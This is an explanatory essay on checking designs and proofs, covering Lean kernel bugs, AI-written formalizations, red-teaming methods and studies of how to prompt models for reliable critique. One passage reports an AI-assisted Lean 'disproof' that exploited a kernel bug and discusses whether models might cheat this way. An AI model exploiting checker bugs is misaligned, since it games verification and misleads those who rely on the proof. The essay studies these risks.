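The main theorem also has a gap, because a program that returned its input unchanged in both directions would satisfy it without compressing anything. De Moura reports that lean-zip also passed the test suite of zlib, the library it reimplements, which is separate evidence that it works as intended.

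A proof about a design leaves even more unchecked, because someone still has to write the code. Antithesis, a software-testing company, makes this point about Raft, a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across machines. Raft's formal specification supports its core design, but each implementation also depends on its programmers' assumptions.

### When the checker is wrong

The kernel can have bugs as well. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which concerns repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding 1 if it is odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the proof, written with AI assistance, exploited a kernel bug. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, because that version had an unrelated bug, which was no longer in the current version.

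Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, wrote that he knew of no case of an independent checker catching an error that a kernel had missed. De Moura's account, published two days later, describes some. An AI system at OpenAI had found other mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second checker therefore helps, if both are up to date.

Errors outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows a nonsensical proof that Lean's editor marked as checked because of a bug in how Lean handles text, not in the kernel's logic. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends treating unreviewed AI-written proofs as possibly malicious and checking them with separate tools.

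Lean's developers have since applied formal verification to the checkers themselves. The main example in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) is con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy supervision by the Lean developer Joachim Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes that would let con-leche accept a contradiction, assuming that the underlying set theory is consistent.

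The proof doesn't cover the compiler or runtime that con-leche depends on. To reduce the risk from bugs there, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into the Rust programming language and proved that the translation follows the same checking algorithm. The two versions depend on different compilers, which are unlikely to share a bug. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, in about 100 seconds, so a second check need not take long.

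It is reasonable to worry that models might cheat by exploiting kernel bugs, but Breitner says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he hasn't seen an agent try this without being asked. Mathematicians used con-leche in November to check the AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

### How AI changed the cost

Until recently, the main obstacle to formal verification was the work involved, and for most software it was cheaper to fix the bugs. Kleppmann gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. By 2009, its developers had proved 8,700 lines of code correct, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. That is about half a working day and 23 lines of proof for each line of code.

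Two of the largest projects of 2026 were in mathematics.

| Project | Work | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|
| seL4, by 2009 | 20 person-years | 200,000 lines |
| Fermat's Last Theorem, August 2026 | Dozens of Claude agents for 11 days | 13 million lines |
| Classification of finite simple groups, October 2026 | Dozens of agents for 24 days | 43.1 million lines |

Anthropic reports that the Fermat proof used about six billion tokens of output and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities but wrote none of the mathematics. The classification of finite simple groups identifies the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 people wrote its original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed the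 agents.

These figures overstate how much the effort of verifying software has fallen. Both mathematical projects started from published proofs, whereas the seL4 team had to work out its own. Line count is also a poor measure because models write long proofs. Even so, the seL4 team could not have produced either of these proofs in less than a month.

The classification project also exposed errors in papers that specialists had relied on. Most were minor, such as typos, wrong table entries and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The largest concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (Cook, 2026) reports that the published proof was wrong but the theorem is true. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved it by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized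 in Lean*. A proof checker needs the whole argument, so it cannot accept a step just because the conclusion sounds right, as a reader can.

Verifying ordinary software also takes less work and money than it used to. Liang's *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) reports that lean-zip took about 660 sessions with Claude Code over two months. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a smaller project, verifying part of a program that decompresses Zstandard files. Several models could prove four properties of the code that builds the program's decoding tables, including that every entry leads to a valid next state. The proofs took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription.

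The models had to rewrite some of the code to make it easier to prove, and the finished program was ten times slower than the standard one. The author warns that the method may not scale to larger systems. The author also tried to prove that functions in assembly, a low-level language that can run faster, were equivalent to their Lean versions, but succeeded only for tiny functions. De Moura similarly notes that lean-zip had a clear published standard to follow and was simpler than a database or a distributed system.

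Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in formal verification, reported in August 2026 that it had rewritten a parser from the Linux kernel in Rust. It proved in Lean that no input can cause undefined behaviour, in which a program may do anything. The proof does not rule out the parser running forever, so a user who needs an answer for every input would need another proof.

### Checking what the specification means

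As proofs become easier to produce, more of the difficulty lies in deciding what to prove. Even a one-line statement can be wrong. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard writes Fermat's Last Theorem as "aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ" for natural numbers and n of at least 3. Lean accepts this as well-formed, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Anthropic guarded against this kind of mistake by having a program compare its theorem with the statement already in Mathlib.

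The statement of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to check because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. He considers the proof's existence the best evidence that the statement is right. If a definition had left out one of these groups, the theorem would be false and no valid proof could exist. A definition that was too broad might be harder to notice.

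A formal proof may also accompany a paper without proving its main result. OpenAI released Lean code with 290 theorems in October, and Buzzard reports that about 38 of those files don't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed they did. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found a different mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow, where the Lean proof doesn't follow the argument written for human readers, so checking one doesn't check the other.

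Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. No program can therefore guarantee a faithful translation of every text. This result concerns the worst case, so an engineer can't use it to estimate how often a model will mistranslate a short specification.

A language model can still help by drafting the specification and translating it back into plain language. Kleppmann suggests both uses and considers the risk of losing subtleties manageable. For the lock service, the engineer could show a model the rule that accepted numbers never fall and ask for a harmful sequence of events that the rule allows. A good answer would be the lost update. A wrong answer would waste little time, because a model checker can test whether the specification allows the sequence, and the engineer only has to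 decide whether it is harmful.

A slow, simple program can also serve as the specification. De Moura proposes that a person and a model write an obviously correct version, and that the model then write a fast one and prove that the two always give the same result. For the counter, the simple version would handle one request at a time and add 1 for each. Even a failed proof can reveal that the specification depends on a wrong assumption.

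In the Fermat project, agents usually checked whether a statement was true before other agents tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* says this caught several false statements early. The same check would not have found the fault in the lock service's specification, because the rule about accepted numbers is true. A reviewer also has to check whether a true statement is strong enough.

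Engineering designs also depend on physical assumptions, which a proof or calculation can't confirm. In *Large Language Models for Model-Based Robot Design*, Wilhelm, Zhou and Napp (2026) had GPT-5.5 choose parts for a quadcopter and a small line-following robot. When it chose the parts directly, none of its 30 designs could pass all the engineering checks. Of these, 23 broke at least one constraint, and for the other seven, the catalogue lacked a figure needed for the checks.

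The researchers then used GPT-5.5 to draft the engineering model instead. It wrote the equations and constraints, such as how the motor's power limits the payload, and a designer inspected and corrected them. A conventional solver then searched the catalogues for the best combinations of cost, speed and payload. The solver guarantees that its designs satisfy the final model, but not that the physical robots will work.

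Whether a design passed often depended on the model used to check it. An expert had independently written another model of the line-following robot, and the solver found 69 optimal designs for it. Only 29 of those designs clearly satisfied the model that GPT-5.5 had helped write. Of the 34 designs found for that model, seven satisfied the expert's. The two models disagreed most about the battery. The expert's model used the full listed energy, while the other allowed for losses and assumed that only part of the charge was usable. The 23 rejected designs may also not all have been bad, because GPT-5.5 never saw the constraints used to judge them.

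Changes to the assumptions had a similar effect within a single model. The solver found 43 optimal designs for an early version, and 19 of them broke the constraints of the final one. Between the two versions, the designer added drag at the robot's rear contact point, chose more cautious values for some constants and made changes based on earlier physical observations. The solver's guarantee was just as valid for the early version. An engineer could find such errors by reading the assumptions, but would still have to measure some of the values, such as friction and losses in the drivetrain.

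## What does structured red-teaming add?

An engineer who writes a specification usually hopes the design will meet it, and can easily overlook a convenient assumption. Structured red-teaming gives the search for such assumptions to people who succeed when the design fails. The table compares its five parts, as applied to the repaired lock service, with what happens when someone shows a chatbot the design and asks "What is wrong with this?"

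| Part | A red team | "What is wrong with this?" |
|---|---|---|
| A claim to break | "The file never loses a change that the storage has accepted" | The model decides what to question |
| A scope | The team may pause programs and delay messages, but may not alter the storage | The model may comment on anything, including the names of variables |
| Adversaries | Two engineers who did not design the service and are rewarded for breaking it | A model that gains nothing from finding a fault |
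| What counts as a break | A sequence of events that ends with a lost change | Any criticism that sounds reasonable |
| A duty to respond | The designers must correct each fault or explain in writing why they accept it | The author can ignore the answer |

The lost update that a valid proof failed to rule out would count as a break here, because client B overwrites a change that the storage had accepted from client A. A complaint that a 30-second lease is too short would not count unless the team could show how the short lease leads to a lost change.

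A designer can specify the claim, the scope and the standard of evidence in a request to a model. The other two parts depend on people, because someone has to want the attack to succeed and someone else has to deal with the result.

### Assuming that the project has failed

A team can attack a design before anyone builds it. One of the simplest ways is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein devised. *Performing a Project Premortem* (Klein, 2007) describes how team members assume that the project has already failed and ask what went wrong, whereas in an ordinary critique they ask what might go wrong. Each person writes down reasons for the failure before the group discusses them.

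The method is meant to help people voice doubts they are reluctant to raise. *The premortem* describes one of Klein's examples, a military project to develop algorithms for planning air campaigns. A team member who had previously kept quiet pointed out that the algorithms wouldn't run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already knew a shortcut that would solve the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

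A model could have supplied that information only if someone had told it about the laptops. It also has no job or friendships to protect, so it doesn't need the exercise to make criticism safe. Changing the question might still help. Klein cites research from 1989 in which imagining that an event had already happened made people 30% better at identifying the reasons for it, though this result may not carry over to models.

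The premortem question also assumes a fault, so a model will list causes even for a sound design. When Shahriar and colleagues stressed the danger of missing a vulnerability, models flagged more harmless code as well as more vulnerable code. A premortem could have the same effect, so the model's answers are better treated as things to check than as findings.

### A STRIDE pass over the lock service

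Security specialists use a more systematic method called threat modelling. They map how a system could be attacked, list the threats, and check whether the design has a defence against each one. STRIDE, a checklist that originated at Microsoft, divides threats into six categories whose initials form its name. A pass over the repaired lock service might look like this:

| Category | Question | What the design leaves open |
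|---|---|---|
| Spoofing (pretending to be someone else) | Can a program obtain a lease in another client's name? | How clients prove who they are |
| Tampering (changing data without permission) | Can a program invent a number instead of obtaining one? | Whether the storage checks that the lock service issued the number |
| Repudiation (denying an action) | Could the team find out who made a bad change? | Whether the storage keeps a record of writes |
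| Information disclosure | Can a program read the file without the lock? | Whether the storage checks reads as well as writes |
| Denial of service | Can one client keep all the others out? | Whether a client can take one lease after another |
| Elevation of privilege (gaining extra rights) | Can a program that should only read the file also change it? | Whether readers and writers get different permissions |

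The second row shows a fault that none of the earlier examples did. If a faulty or hostile client sends an enormous number and the storage accepts it, the storage will then reject all legitimate writes because their numbers are lower.

But someone could answer all six questions and still miss the paused client. STRIDE is about attackers, and client A is an honest program that resumes at a bad moment. Tampering is the closest category, but reviewers usually use it to look for someone who might change the data without permission, and A had permission when it started. A premortem that began with "the file is corrupted" would be more likely to lead reviewers to the pause, because it allows any cause.

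Language models can already fill in tables like this one. SE Radio's *Matthew Adams on AI Threat Modeling and Stride GPT* (2024) features a tool, made by a security manager at the bank Citi, that uses a language model to apply STRIDE. *Secure By Design* (Oswald, 2026), a paper from the security training organisation SANS, examines how well language models create comprehensive threat models from technical design documents, particularly when also given details of the product's infrastructure and where it will run.

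That information could change most of the lock service's rows. For instance, if the company's network already verifies every program's identity, the first row needs no further work. A model with only the design document would either report a missing defence or assume that one exists. Farrag's reviewer similarly missed more of the omitted decisions when it lacked the design conversation.

A threat model written by a language model still needs an expert to check it. *AI And the TMM*, a set of conference slides on threat modelling, describes a shift from needing security expertise to do the work to needing it to validate the AI's work. Validation may take less time, but it requires much the same knowledge. A plausible answer in the wrong place in a STRIDE table is harder to notice than an empty row.

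### Challenges to a safety argument

In an assurance case, the equivalent of an attack is a defeater, an argument or piece of evidence that undermines one of the case's claims. For the original lock service, a defeater of "only one client can write at a time" would be that a client can pause, lose its lease and write anyway. In eliminative argumentation, engineers build confidence in a claim by looking for defeaters and dealing with them one by one. How convincing a safety argument is depends on how thorough this search was, so *CoDefeater* (2024) explored whether language models could help with it.

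The quality of the models' defeaters is hard to judge because experts disagree about them. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) analysed 171 defeaters that an earlier project had generated with AI for two industrial assurance cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and one for the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from damage. Two human experts had scored three parts of each defeater: what the flaw is, where in the argument it occurs and why it matters. Each part received 0 if missing or unusable, 1 if generic and 2 if specific and reasonable.

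One defeater was the objection that the collider's argument relied entirely on a single system for detecting stray beams. It scored 2 for "what" and "where" but only 1 for "why", because its only rationale was the assumption that the detection system might fail.

The table shows how far the experts agreed, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Part of the defeater | Cruise control | Collider |
|---|---|---|
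| What | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Where | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Why | −0.02 | 0.15 |

For the cruise control, the experts gave the same score to 42 of 75 reasons. If each had used every score as often as they did but assigned them at random, they would have agreed on about 43. Both experts gave most reasons a 2, which tends to lower kappa, but their raw agreement of 56% was also poor.

Each expert thought at least two thirds of the cruise-control reasons were specific and reasonable, so the model's output looked good on average. The experts' scores are much less useful for deciding which defeaters deserve an engineer's time. The scores also measure how well the model expressed an objection, not whether the car or the collider has the weakness it describes.

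Rohlinger and colleagues propose automating the scoring. They trained small classifiers on defeaters that the experts had scored identically, and report an average F1 score of 0.84, a measure that combines precision and recall. Such a classifier can apply a shared standard more consistently than a tired reviewer, but it had no shared standard to learn from where the experts disagreed. They also cite Graydon's criticism that researchers now use "defeater" for hazards and failures as well as for flaws in an argument, so a general search for defeaters may not replace a proper safety analysis.

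A red team avoids some of this disagreement by deciding before it starts what counts as a break. This is easier for the lock service, where a lost change clearly counts as one, than for an argument that a car is acceptably safe.

### Attacks on the running system

Premortems, STRIDE and defeaters all work from a description of a system. Once the system exists, attackers can also run it, and they may find faults that don't appear in the description.

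Suppose the lock service's document correctly says that the storage rejects lower numbers, but the programmer stored the numbers as text. The storage then compares them character by character and treats 10 as lower than 9, because 1 comes before 9. As a result, the tenth lease holder can't write. No reviewer could find this bug from the document, but a test that took out ten leases would expose it. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found around verified systems were often of this kind.

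Someone reading a design can suppose that a client pauses at the worst moment, while a tester has to make it happen and may run the service for weeks without hitting that moment by chance. Reading also works before there is anything to run, when the design is easier to change. A team with the time should do both, and should attack a separate copy of the system so that a successful attack does no damage.

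### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Attackers who can't run a system can still do much better if they see the evidence behind the document that describes it. In August 2026, Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the section on AI automating research and development. This was only partly a red-team exercise, because METR's task was to assess the argument, not defeat it. But the review had a stated claim, a set scope and a threshold to test the claim against.

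Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor mattered because of a threshold in the company's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause.

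METR also received a private version of the report. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), that version's central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above 2 was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

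In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low but disputes whether they were below the threshold, and considers it plausible that they had already crossed it. Someone with only the public report could have wondered about the wording but couldn't have calculated the 1.97.

The access was extensive but incomplete. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the project for over eleven weeks. The team held about 15 interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They saw scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models themselves. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check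 of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety.

The same project produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and information about bottlenecks and forecasts. Its reason was that these details could help other developers speed up.

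Readers can still examine the benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's main analysis of them gives a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable choices give factors from 1.1 to 2.9. The public has to rely on METR's judgement of the evidence that would narrow this range. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from the company, and that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

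A lighter review shows the trade-off between access and openness. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the power to veto their review but redacted nothing from it. However, the reviewers had much less evidence for challenging the company's claims.

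Reviewers can also update a review after the first version. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. The update took into account changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report.

### When an attack fails

An attack that others can reproduce demonstrates a flaw regardless of who found it. For example, a sequence of events in which the lock service loses a change is equally good evidence whether it came from an expert, a student or a model.

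A red team's failure to find a fault is stronger evidence that a design is sound when the team is more capable. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of having a serious fault. If the red team would find such a fault 90% of the time, a report that it found nothing lowers that chance to 9%. If the team would find it only 20% of the time, the same report lowers the chance only to 44%.

A report of a failed attack should therefore state who the attackers were, how long they worked and what they could see and do. The account of the attack on lean-zip gives the number of tests and the hours they took. These figures show that the search for memory errors was serious, but the search provides little evidence about other kinds of error. A red team that wasn't allowed to pause programs could miss the lock service's best-known fault even after a year of attacks.

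The designers can estimate the attackers' skill by secretly planting a few faults and counting how many the attackers find. The estimate will probably be too high, since Mahmud's reviewers missed real hardware bugs more often than artificial ones. Red-teaming results also go out of date. A design that withstood attacks by the models of 2025 may not withstand those of late 2026, which are much better at finding security flaws, so designers who rely on such a result have to repeat the attack as the attackers improve.

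## Which ways of asking make the critique more reliable?

Researchers have tested several ways of asking a model for a review, mostly on research papers and code. Some make the model better at telling faulty work from sound work, while others mainly change how readily it objects.

### Questions and claims

In *Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested how much the wording of a message affects sycophancy. The researchers started with 40 yes-or-no questions on which people reasonably disagree, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They turned each question into ten claims that varied in certainty, from a plain statement to "I am convinced that...". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version. Two models scored the answers from 0 to 15 for signs of sycophancy, such as flattery and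 excessive agreement.

Answers to claims scored 24 percentage points higher than answers to questions, which scored close to zero. The scores rose as the user sounded more certain, and were somewhat higher for "I believe" than for "the user believes".

Dubois and colleagues then estimated how much different remedies cut the odds of a higher score. The estimated reduction was 46% for telling the model to answer a claim "without being sycophantic", 62% for telling it to restate the claim as a question and answer the question, and 81% for having another model rewrite the claim as a question first. It was only 21% for replacing "I" with "the user".

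Part of the gap between questions and claims may come from the scoring, because a question states no opinion for the answer to agree with. The topics were hobbies, relationships, mental health and medicine, and the questions had no single right answer, so the study can't show whether the answers became more accurate. It also included no technical designs. The closest evidence comes from mathematics, where Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected far more false statements when asked to judge them than when asked to prove them.

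Asking "What is wrong with this design?" implies that there is a fault, just as calling it "our proven design" implies that there is none. A more neutral question is "Can the file lose a change that the storage has accepted?", which the model can answer yes or no.

### Reasons before verdicts

A language model writes its answer from start to finish, so an explanation that follows a verdict comes too late to change it. The standard request in RTLReviewBench, the hardware test, put the verdict first. In 15 responses, the model gave a verdict and then reached the opposite one in its explanation. For example, Gemma 4 called a module correct and then explained that it computed the wrong logical function.

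Mahmud tried two changes on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4. Putting the reason before the verdict raised accuracy by 7.9 percentage points on average. Telling the models to trace the circuit step by step after the verdict lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, although it made the answers about three times as long. Making both changes raised accuracy by 13.2 points.

The gain came from fewer false rejections, but two of the three models also missed more bugs. The table shows the effect of making both changes, with d′ calculated from the two error rates.

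| Model | Bugs missed | Correct modules rejected | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% → 8.8% | 58.8% → 19.3% | 1.9 → 2.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.6% → 14.0% | 53.5% → 18.4% | 1.8 → 2.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 3.5% → 3.5% | 38.6% → 15.8% | 2.1 → 2.8 |

Gemma 4 became clearly better at telling buggy modules from correct ones. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy rose by nearly 12 points, but its d′ hardly changed, so it mostly became less likely to reject modules. That is still useful in a reviewer that was rejecting half of all correct modules, but a team that worries more about missed bugs than false alarms might not want it.

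Models that already reason at length before answering gained little. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy stayed at 97.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 96.9% to 98.2%. The order therefore matters most for a small, cheap model or one with its reasoning turned off.

Asking for an explanation doesn't guarantee better reasoning. Jin and Chen found that models rejected more correct programs when they also had to explain their answers and propose corrections. Every request asked for the verdict first, so the written explanations can't have caused the extra rejections. The wording may have caused them. The longest request asked for a justification and a fix only if the answer was no, which could have suggested that no was the expected answer.

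### Instructions and tools

Claude Code, the agent in the test on astrophysics and machine-learning papers, could run programs and fetch other papers whichever prompt it received. With the one-sentence request, it read each astrophysics paper and replied. With the structured prompt, it typically took nine turns per paper and wrote and ran 21 Python scripts in all.

Zubeldia and colleagues also tried a short checklist that named four kinds of error and gave an example of each. The full prompt added instructions on how to look for them. The table compares the three prompts, with percentages for astrophysics before the slash and for machine learning after it.

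| Prompt | Errors found by one call to Claude Opus 4.7 | Errors found by Claude Code, running the same model | Claude Code's objections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence | 36.7 / 43.9 | 28.8 / 34.4 | 7.4 / 7.4 |
| Checklist (471 words) | 52.5 / 65.9 | 53.1 / 66.7 | 16.7 / 12.0 |
| Full instructions (5,946 words) | 53.3 / 72.2 | 61.0 / 73.3 | 3.5 / 6.8 |

Replacing the one-sentence request with the full instructions raised Claude Code's detection rate by 32.2 points in astrophysics and 38.9 in machine learning. With only the one-sentence request, the agent found fewer errors than a single call to the same model without tools. With the full instructions, the tools added 7.8 points in astrophysics, mainly by catching errors in numbers and mathematics, which a script can check. In machine learning they added 1.1 points, which could be chance.

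The checklist produced most of the gain in detection, but in astrophysics it more than doubled the share of Claude Code's objections that were false. Most of the extra false objections were about mathematics. The full instructions avoided this problem, but with them a review took about nine minutes instead of one and a half and cost roughly five times as much.

Longer instructions don't suit every model. In astrophysics, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% of the errors with the checklist but only about 61% with either of the other prompts.

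An engineer should probably expect smaller gains than these, because the checklist named the same four kinds of error that the team had planted, and a designer rarely knows beforehand what kinds of fault a design has. The full instructions also roughly halved the number of general objections, which were rarely wrong. A checklist for a design should therefore end with an open question about anything it has left out.

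A model with access to a source may not open it. Claude Code could have fetched the cited papers but never did, even with the full instructions. Skepthical, which has to fetch them, found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, compared with Claude Code's 26.7%. In machine learning, where the models knew more of the literature, Skepthical found 53.3% and Claude Code 60.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. Skepthical also combines models from three companies, so retrieval may not account for its whole lead in astrophysics.

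For the lock service, the storage product's documentation is the equivalent of a cited paper. Asking the model to quote what the documentation says about late writes is more likely to make it open the documentation than mentioning that the documentation is available.

How a system reads a long document also matters. Nguyen and colleagues found that OpenAIReview, with its running summary, had detection rates 10 to 18 percentage points higher than a single request for false claims, faulty reasoning and errors in experimental design. For small changes to the mathematics, it detected 47.3%, compared with 45.8% for a single request. A summary of earlier passages adds little when the error is visible within one line.

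### A fresh session

People often ask a model to check something it has just written. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether the check works better in a new session that contains only the finished work. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 Python functions, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Five errors were then planted in each, and the same model reviewed them under several conditions. The reviews were scored by F1, which combines the detection rate with precision.

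| Where the review took place | F1 score |
|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 28.6% |
| Original session, first review | 27.1% |
| New session, finished work and the original request | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review | 21.7% |

Only the difference between the first and last rows is statistically solid. A second review is therefore better in a new session than in the old one, but the experiment doesn't show that a second review in a new session is better than the first review in the old one. An earlier version of the paper claimed that it was. Song withdrew the claim after finding that the advantage came from one of three runs and that the records of another run could not be trusted as the model's own output.

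A better reason to start a new session is that it removes the author's arguments and the model's earlier praise. It also removes the team's decisions, so the team should list those in the new session, without the discussion that led to them.

### More than one reviewer

The best single system in the psychology test found 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all the systems together found 93. But when Litvak ran the same models three times, the repeats found nothing new. Mahmud got a similar result with circuits. Taking the majority of five answers from one model left accuracy unchanged or lowered it by up to 1.3 points, because all five answers were the same for 93% to 94% of the modules. A model's mistakes are mostly systematic, so it tends to repeat them when asked again.

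Different models make some different mistakes, but it is less clear how much their mistakes differ. Kim and colleagues compared every finding in one review with every finding in another review of the same paper. When two models wrote the reviews, 21% of these pairs of findings made the same criticism of the same thing, compared with 3% when two people wrote them. This overlap between models seems hard to reconcile with the large gain from pooling in psychology.

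The percentages depend partly on how many findings each review contains. Two identical reviews with four findings each produce 16 pairs, of which four match, or 25%. With nine findings each, they produce 81 pairs, of which nine match, or 11%. The models averaged about four findings and the people about nine, so 21% and 3% exaggerate the difference between the two groups.

The limit of five findings probably matters too, because models that can list only five problems will often list the same prominent ones. The systems in the psychology test made between 12 and 70 comments per paper, which left room for less obvious points.

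Kim and colleagues also found that adding models helps, though less than it would if the models' criticisms were independent. One model raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, and three models together raised 46%. Three independent models would have raised about 61%, while three that always made the same points would have stayed at 27%.

The value of a second reviewer also depends on the kind of error. Across all the astrophysics errors, the correlation between Skepthical's and Claude Code's detections was 0.27. For errors in citations and numbers it was about 0.04, so whether one system found an error barely predicted whether the other would.

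Pooling reviews also combines their false objections. In psychology, the best system made 512 comments, and all eleven systems together made 3,641. Someone who read all of them would learn of 22 more planted errors than the best system found, but many of the extra comments are repeats and an unknown number are wrong. If two reviewers each reject 10% of sound designs and their mistakes are independent, a team that acts on an objection from either will reject 19% of sound designs.

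Mahmud's results show this trade-off with real counts.

| Rule for rejecting a module | Buggy modules accepted (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 objects | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash objects | 0 | 15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro objects | 1 | 6 |
| Haiku or Flash objects | 0 | 16 |
| Haiku and Pro both object | 4 | 1 |
| At least two of Haiku, Pro and gpt-oss-120b object | 1 | 3 |

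Accepting an objection from either Haiku or Flash caught every bug but kept nearly all the false rejections from both models. Requiring Haiku and Pro to agree left one false rejection and missed four bugs. A majority vote of three models looks best, but Mahmud picked those three after seeing the results. Choosing three models on one part of the data and testing them on the rest gave 97.4% accuracy, the same as the best single model.

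Voting makes more sense for a verdict than for a list of findings. A vote would discard any finding that only one reviewer raised, and those are the findings that make pooling reviews worthwhile. It is better to keep every finding and test each one.

Disagreement between models can also show where testing is most needed. Haiku and Pro gave the same verdict on 219 of the 228 modules and were right about 217 of them. A team could simulate the nine modules on which the models disagreed and accept a small risk of error on the rest.

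### A review procedure for the lock service

A team could check the repaired lock service with the following procedure. Nobody has tested the whole procedure, and the evidence for its parts comes from other kinds of work.

1. Ask a neutral question. The team asks "Can the file lose a change that the storage has accepted?" and doesn't say who wrote the design or how well it has worked so far. *Direct evidence: questions draw less sycophancy than claims on everyday and medical topics. Inference: the same holds for designs.*

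2. Start a fresh session. The team supplies the description, the storage's documentation and a list of decisions, such as the 30-second lease. It leaves out the conversation in which it settled on them. *Direct evidence, but mixed: a new session beats a second review in the old one, and not clearly a first review. Inference: a list of decisions can replace the conversation.*

3. Require evidence for each finding, and ask for it before the verdict. A claim that the file can lose a change needs a numbered sequence of events that ends with the loss, and a quotation of the rule that permits each step. If the model thinks something is missing, it should say where it looked. If it lacks a fact, it should ask a question instead of objecting. *Direct evidence: reasoning before the verdict reduces false rejections by weaker models reviewing circuits. Inference: requiring evidence makes findings more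 accurate. Kim and colleagues required quotations from every model, so they had nothing to compare the requirement with, and some of the findings were still wrong.*

4. Use models from two companies. Each receives the same request in its own session, and neither sees the other's answer. The team merges the lists and removes duplicates but keeps findings that only one model raised. One model might notice the lost update that a valid proof failed to rule out, while the other approves the design. *Direct evidence: different models find different planted errors in psychology papers. Inference: two models are enough to get most of the benefit for a design.*

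5. Plant a fault as a check. In a separate copy, the team changes the storage's rule for rejecting late writes so that it compares each write only with earlier writes from the same client. The new sentence looks much like the old one, but A's late write now overwrites B's. Both models review this copy in new sessions. If a model misses the fault, its approval of the real design deserves little weight. If it finds the fault, that proves less, because a reviewer that finds only half of such faults would pass this check half the time. With three planted faults, it would find them all only one time in eight. *Inference: planted errors have measured reviewers in research, but nobody has shown that a team judges a review better after planting one.*

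6. Have a person test the findings. For the lost update, an engineer can write a small program with two clients and a counter and replay the model's sequence of events. If an increment goes missing, the finding is right. If a finding rests on a requirement that isn't in the specification, the engineer instead checks whether anyone needs it. When the work under review is code, Jin and Chen propose treating the model's suggested fix as evidence and running tests on both the original and the corrected version. If the original passes them all, the tests give no support to the objection. *Inference: the models' error rates show that someone has to check their findings, but nobody has measured how much this procedure improves a finished design.*

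Repairing the lost update changes what the storage has to do, so the new version needs its own review in another fresh session.
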